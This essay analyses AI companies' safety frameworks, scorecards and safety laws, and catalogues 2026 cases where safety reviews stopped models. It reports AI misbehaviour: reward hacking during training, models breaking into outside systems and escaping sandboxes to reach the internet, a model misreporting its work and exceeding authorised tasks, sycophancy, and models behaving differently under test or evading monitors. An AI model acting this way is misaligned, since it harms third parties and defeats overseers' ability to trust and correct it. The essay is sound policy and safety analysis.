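The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help once it has the equipment.

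Suppose a new model may have reached the High threshold in biology. OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. The tests cover each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. OpenAI has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. It treats the results of even a thorough test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

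The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group may find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. It also weighs other evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its finding.

If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. To rule out misuse, OpenAI can argue that users won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The advisory group then recommends a release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.

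The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

| Step | What OpenAI fixed in advance | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Descriptions of High and Critical | What counts as "meaningful" help |
| Test | Scores that suggest a crossing | Whether other evidence outweighs the scores |
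| Safeguards | Needed before release at High, and during development at Critical | How much risk may remain |
| Decision | The chief executive decides and the board can reverse him | Whether to follow the advisory group |
| Changes to the rules | A review at least once a year | What to change |

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

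As with other decisions, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides, so the person whom the rule constrains can rewrite it. In the signalling model described earlier, a careless company gains from adopting a stop rule once it can escape the rule in a third of cases, but that model assumes that escaping has no drawback. At OpenAI it has some drawback, because the company documents the advisory group's reasoning, employees can usually obtain a summary, and OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases. These practices make it harder for the chief executive to overrule the group quietly, though he can still overrule it.

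### What the text demands and what it allows

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed this version using the theory of affordances, which concerns the actions that an object makes easier or harder. They sorted passages of the framework into categories of different strengths. The strongest, "demand" and "refuse", are for things that nobody can work around, such as a locked door. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" are weaker; a sign asking visitors to knock is a "request". "Allow" is neutral. Coggins and colleagues applied these categories to the three decision-makers: the chief executive, the advisory group and the board's committee.

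They also compared the framework with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. They found that the framework doesn't demand evaluation in any category. It requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, which include discrimination, misinformation and fraud.

Coggins and colleagues' most important conclusion is that OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to release models with High or Critical abilities against the advisory group's advice. He appoints the group's members and chair, decides how much money and staff the work receives, and may reject the group's advice. Under the framework, the group also cannot "filibuster", meaning hold up a decision by failing to take part.

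That conclusion follows directly from the text, but some of Coggins and colleagues' other conclusions are weaker. They classify nothing in the framework as a demand, partly because it is a PDF file and can't physically stop anyone. Every company's policy would fail that test, so the category can't separate a strict policy from a lax one. Their count of 18 neglected categories applies only to this framework, and they acknowledge that OpenAI tests for problems such as bias and false statements elsewhere.

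"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" also claims that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" abilities for severe harm. OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions, so it would be fairer to say that OpenAI allows these releases than that it encourages them.

Coggins and colleagues also doubted the board's independence, because they believed Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped lead its safety committee. They relied on OpenAI's original 2024 announcement of the committee. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, and Altman left. The board is therefore a better check than they thought, at least formally. They also noted that the board's attempt to hold Altman to account in 2023 failed.

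A different criticism concerns how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but warns readers not to treat the list as definitive.

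### Has OpenAI changed the framework since?

Under the one strict rule in the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI will halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had not yet specified any, explaining that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The threshold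 therefore affected the company's work before anyone had confirmed that Astra had crossed it.

Later that month OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. OpenAI may have to stop under the rule, but it decides for itself what will allow it to resume. Outsiders could not use the 2025 text to check whether the safeguards were good enough, because it contained no standard for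 them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes procedures that go beyond the 2025 text. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its wider release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

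These are substantial changes to how OpenAI works, but the wording about oversight is no firmer than before. OpenAI writes that the advisory group and the board's committee "may" review and oversee its decisions.

### Twelve frameworks against the standards of older industries

OpenAI's framework is one of the stronger ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). They gave lower scores for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". The table shows seven of the twelve companies.

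| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

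The median score across all twelve was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best commitments combined would score 75%. In risk analysis, the best commitments combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for frontier AI. Low scores in governance are harder to excuse, because older industries have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could adopt now.

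No company scored above 10% for a process to discover unknown kinds of risk. None set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Four companies earned 50%, the highest score, for promising to stop development if their safeguards fell short. OpenAI's promise did not cover withdrawing a model already in use, Meta's applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

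OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee but 50% for its ability to challenge management, because the company's leaders can decide without it. Coggins and colleagues reached a harsher verdict because they mainly asked whether the group could stop anything.

Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard for a young field, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that the company is reckless. Three of the researchers had helped to write the standard, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose the work for G42 and publish the reasoning behind every score, so others can check it.

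Scoring a document also can't show how a company behaves. A careful company will score badly if it publishes little, and a careless one can score well with a detailed policy it ignores. The scores reflect whether a company has a procedure, not whether the procedure is any good, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that these companies face less pressure to carry out their promises.

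### How the promises changed

Frameworks also change, and several have become less specific. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions and found changes such as these:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating" research from "historical rates" |
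| Google DeepMind | Named three councils that oversee safety | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| OpenAI | A dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk | No such effort |
| Anthropic | Would pause training if it lacked the required safeguards | No pledge to pause alone |

A company can make its framework vaguer without becoming less careful. It may have found that the old threshold measured the wrong thing, or improved its practice while simplifying its public document. Google DeepMind's newer version also covers more, including manipulation and models used only inside the company. But xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or become less careful.

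xAI's draft safety framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. xAI may have had a technical reason for the change, and a draft is not a final commitment, but the timing is suspicious because it is what we would expect if the company were avoiding its own rule.

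### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's change mattered most because the company had promised in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise that Anthropic would pause regardless of what competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

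Version 3 widened an exception that was already in the earlier version. Under that exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The main one is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, customers and researchers may move to less careful developers, and the world may be no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had made a similar point about fixed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also cite the argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's risk assessments, because staff who know that a certain result would halt their work have a reason to find that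 the model falls just short of it.

Critics can accept that a lone pause has limited effect and still object to Anthropic's new condition. At most one company can have a significant lead, and when the leading developers are level, none does. If they all adopted the condition, none would have to pause when the race was closest. A promise to pause if named rivals do the same would address the problem of competition without exempting every developer.

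### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives the critics' fullest case against this retreat. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
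|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for dangers that could threaten humanity's survival, including loss of control over AI. The top four companies all received higher grades for their frameworks than for existential safety. A company can improve a framework by writing more precise rules, but nobody yet has a proven way to control AI systems much more capable than people.

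The reviewers complained of "moving goalposts" and urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the text of the frameworks, since a company that drops a promise to pause may still decide to pause. The institute also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

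The letter grades look more precise than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The grades also reflect evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's pauses that summer.

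### Have companies kept their promises?

Some broken promises are easy to identify. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They also found that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), although it had committed to share its evaluation results.

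These cases concern publication, which anyone can check. It is much harder to find out whether a company ran every required test, or whether its chief executive overruled the safety staff. A list of known failures will therefore contain more missing documents than missing safeguards, regardless of which is more common.

Vague promises also make a record look better. A company that promises to publish a system card on the day of release breaks its promise if the card comes a week later, while one that promises to share information "as appropriate" can hardly fail. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how much each company promised as well as whether it kept its promises.

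### What changes when the law requires a framework

Axios read the July index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a durable replacement. Governments have begun to build one. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes related duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

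A company that skips a required test under a voluntary framework risks embarrassment, but under SB 53 it may also have broken the law. Still, a $1 million fine is small for a large developer. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than half an hour, so a single fine would not outweigh the profit from an early release. The law will deter such a company mainly if fines for multiple violations add up or if a public case damages its reputation.

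SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if the model has High cybersecurity abilities. But the explanation beside this rule describes a danger from models that can also carry out long tasks without direction. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the rule applies to a model that is skilled at hacking but needs constant direction.

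Some companies have published separate documents to address legal requirements. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond those requirements. If the law applies only to the separate documents, companies could leave their most demanding commitments in documents that regulators cannot enforce.

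The EU gives companies less freedom to set their own standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission can also fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

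Legal deadlines seem to have affected what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all produced fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

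## When has safety review stopped or delayed a model?

Before 2026, there were few public cases of a safety review delaying a model that a company wanted to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and did not know how long they would take, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model that August.

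### Twelve stops in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed at least twelve stops. In the table, a stop is any case in which a company halted, undid or postponed training, testing or internal use, or withheld or restricted a release. "Planned" stops resulted from the company's own tests, monitoring or standards. "Incident" stops came after a model had misbehaved in use or entered a system without permission.

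| Date and company | What raised the alarm | What stopped | How long | What changed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | Signs that the model was cheating in training | Training of Claude Mythos Preview | Three days of training undone | Altered training tasks | Planned |
| April, Anthropic | Faulty training tasks outpacing the checks | Changes to training tasks | About a month | Rebuilt system, new review of repaired tasks | Planned |
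| April, Anthropic | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | General release | February to June, by Amodei's account | Public models carry cyber safeguards | Planned |
| June, OpenAI | Request from the US government | Full release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Staggered release | Government clears the first customers | Government |
| July, OpenAI | Failures in internal use that tests had missed | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Not stated | New tests based on the failures | Incident |
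| August, OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face, early results on Astra | Training of the latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Incident |
| August, OpenAI | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Some work on Astra, then its release | Limited release on 3 September | More refusals, restricted cyber functions | Planned |
| August, Anthropic | Break-ins during outside tests | Cyber tests and riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Live monitoring, rules for outside testers | Incident |
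| September, OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Tighter networks, repaired software | Incident |
| September, OpenAI | Alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Further training of the underlying model | Planned |
| September, Meta | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
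| November, Anthropic | A higher standard, no incident | Training of the next model, general release of some others | At least six weeks for the training | More than 100 staff moved to safety work | Planned |

The table names companies because they mostly write "we" in their posts and rarely identify who made the decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive makes the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

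### Stops that came from a planned review

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but held it back over safety concerns. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement that customers would have noticed.

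This is the best evidence that a review can stop a release. The tests found a fault, executives accepted the finding, and a launch planned for a specific month did not go ahead. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so it did not lose its whole investment.

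OpenAI rated the earlier Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, and its review led to a restricted release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model now refused 91.5% of requests in a test set seeking forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

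OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The company also limited the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers, a safeguard that depends less on the model's good behaviour. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) confirms that this limit was in place at launch. OpenAI planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems.

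Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much this delayed Astra. The limited release began 27 days after the first warning on 7 August, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had not made its intended release date clear.

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons in early April, when it said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, as Gizmodo recalled. By August, the public could use Claude Fable 5, which has cyber safeguards, and selected partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which runs without them. Anthropic released new versions of both in November, but Amodei wrote later that month that the company was holding some frontier models back from general release until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model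 training by six weeks*.

#### Corrections during training

Anthropic also stopped work that no customer would have seen. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training, its models attempt tasks and earn rewards for success. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and restarted from an earlier version without these behaviors.

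By then, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It also discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised some models for their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and put those tasks back only after repairing them.

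To test how much such faults matter, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. The experiment supports the decision to repair the tasks, but the effect would probably be weaker in ordinary training, because Anthropic had picked only faulty tasks.

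#### A delay before training begins

The November case is different because no model had failed a test. Amodei announced the delay in an essay on 30 November, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the details. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted to meet a higher standard before it began. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and reported it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

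The delay was still in effect at the start of December, and Amodei may extend it if he is dissatisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on more capable ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

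### Stops that followed an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

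OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an expansion of the company's monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and test runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which suggests it is more than a formality.

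The company gave two reasons for this pause, the break-in and the early results on Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But in *Path to Astra* it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems, so the table lists the pause as incident-led.

Anthropic's August pauses had a similar cause. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during outside tests. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber tests. It also suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Before resuming the tests, it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers to check that their test environments were sealed. By 31 August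 most of the training had resumed, but some tasks were still awaiting human review.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The August repairs had evidently left gaps. During the new pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults before it resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

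The pause therefore gave OpenAI time to find and fix real weaknesses, though outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring but had not verified the company's claim to have fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

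The remaining incident was less public. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work on a problem for a long time, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access and built new tests based on the failures.

### Counting them

Six of the twelve stops came from planned review, four followed an incident, one came from a government request, and the cause of Meta's is unclear. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive cited the delay when he suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Meta disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test.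 The delay could therefore have come from planned review, from that incident or from both.

The six-to-four split depends on what counts as a review. Neither Anthropic's April freeze nor its November delay came from a finding about a particular model, and without those two the split is four to four.

All four stops that followed incidents affected work inside the companies, and none held back a public release. Planned reviews led to the restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is probably because the companies had put their most developed checks just before launch. But a model can do harm during training or testing, before it reaches the launch review. Anthropic admitted that its security effort in the spring had overlooked tests, especially those that outsiders ran. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI describes a new alignment test that can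 block a model before employees use it.

The count doesn't measure how often review works. Companies choose which stops to disclose, and Anthropic revealed its February rollback only six months later. There is also no list of reviews that found a serious problem but changed nothing. A few such cases have become public, mostly because something went wrong afterwards.

### Warnings that did not stop a launch

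The best-documented case in which review did not stop a release is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025, which OpenAI launched even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI wrote that May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Its launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

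The trial with users had gone well, but it was unlikely to expose the problem because people tend to like flattery. The testers' unease was the only evidence of the problem, and it was not quantified. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after the launch. It then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them precisely, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try updates early. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on a related behaviour, how it reports its work to users. By then OpenAI had test results on such behaviour and acted on them. This is consistent with it having learned from GPT-4o, though other pressures had also grown.

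GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 had also drawn complaints. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI denied cutting corners. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because a model of that generation might well have been harmless without any tests. The report suggests that the date may already have been fixed, which would have made it hard to delay the launch over a bad result.

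OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but its tests found the model harder to monitor through its written reasoning, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI launched it with extra monitoring of that reasoning and of its actions. The company may have been right that better behaviour outweighed the loss, but the safeguard depends partly on monitoring the model's reasoning, which the tests had found harder to do.

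People inside the companies also missed warnings. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use.

In other cases, the review raised no warning. In its assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules. Better tests can help when a review misses a fault, but they would have done little for GPT-4o unless OpenAI had also been willing to delay the launch because of the results.

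### Publicity, timing and pressure

A developer may stop a model after a safety review for another reason, such as publicity. OpenAI discussed its pacing of model development in a policy newsletter that also covered a large investment in Ohio and its proposals for amending California's law on safety frameworks. Both leading developers were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out, so they had investors to reassure.

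A desire for publicity better explains why a company announces a stop than why it makes one quietly. Anthropic said nothing publicly about its February rollback or its April freeze for months. In mid-August it was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, although by its own later account it had probably suspended its riskier training tasks by then. Announcing a pause would have been better for its image. Competition with OpenAI may have influenced its disclosure on 31 August, two weeks after OpenAI's, but the pause had already happened.

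The November delay is more open to suspicion. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. Amodei publicised the delay eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and the price rose about 7% that morning, though index funds were due to buy the shares that day anyway. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. The blog argues that the company delayed only a training run that outsiders could not see, while releasing the products that brought in money on time.

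The best reply comes from the same commentary. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month, and had listed the possible loss of ground to competitors as a risk. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Anthropic very likely did delay the training. It is less clear how much this cost. Anthropic claims to have repeatedly sacrificed revenue, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the company sometimes accepts a cost to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders cannot easily see.

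Commercial timing does not explain the GPT-6.1 decision well. The news broke on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, when OpenAI had good reason to want something new to show. OpenAI might still have had commercial reasons to drop a weak model, but the faults Jain described were specific, and the model had improved in other respects.

Government pressure clearly accounts for one delay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June after a request from the Trump administration, and that customers needed government clearance to use it. The role of government pressure is harder to assess in the other cases. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. But when OpenAI shelved the model, the company's president was due at the White House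 the next day, a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. In those circumstances, executives had more to lose by overruling a bad test result than a year earlier.

Pressure from staff was growing too. Fortune noted that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" echoed a public letter signed by prominent safety experts, and Anthropic wrote that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of development. Beaumont reported that OpenAI researchers had voiced the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff pressure is more a part of the safety explanation than an alternative to it, since someone inside the company has to insist that a test result be acted on.

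If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its alignment tests, OpenAI would probably have released it in October, whatever the politicians were doing. The review therefore seems to have made the difference, even if outside pressure made executives more willing to listen. A company has to repair its systems after a break-in whether or not it has a review process, so the August and September pauses are better evidence that OpenAI can stop than that it can foresee problems. The same reasoning can't be applied to Anthropic's November delay, because there was no single test result that could have gone the other way.

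### Is delay the right measure?

Delaying a launch is easy to report, but it is a poor substitute for reducing harm. Suppose a model would cause harm at a steady rate for 12 months, until its successor replaces it. Launching it a month late without changing it prevents about 8% of the harm if the successor still arrives on time. If the successor is also a month late, the delay only postpones the harm. A repair that cuts the rate of harm by a quarter prevents 25% of it, even if the model launches on schedule.

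Reviews sometimes produce repairs of this kind without any known delay. OpenAI says the British government's AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to enforce its rules better or retrain the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic credits American and British government testers with having "materially improved" the security of its systems. A count of delayed launches would miss this work, as well as Anthropic's decision in April to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and to pause most new product features. That decision slowed the business without stopping a model.

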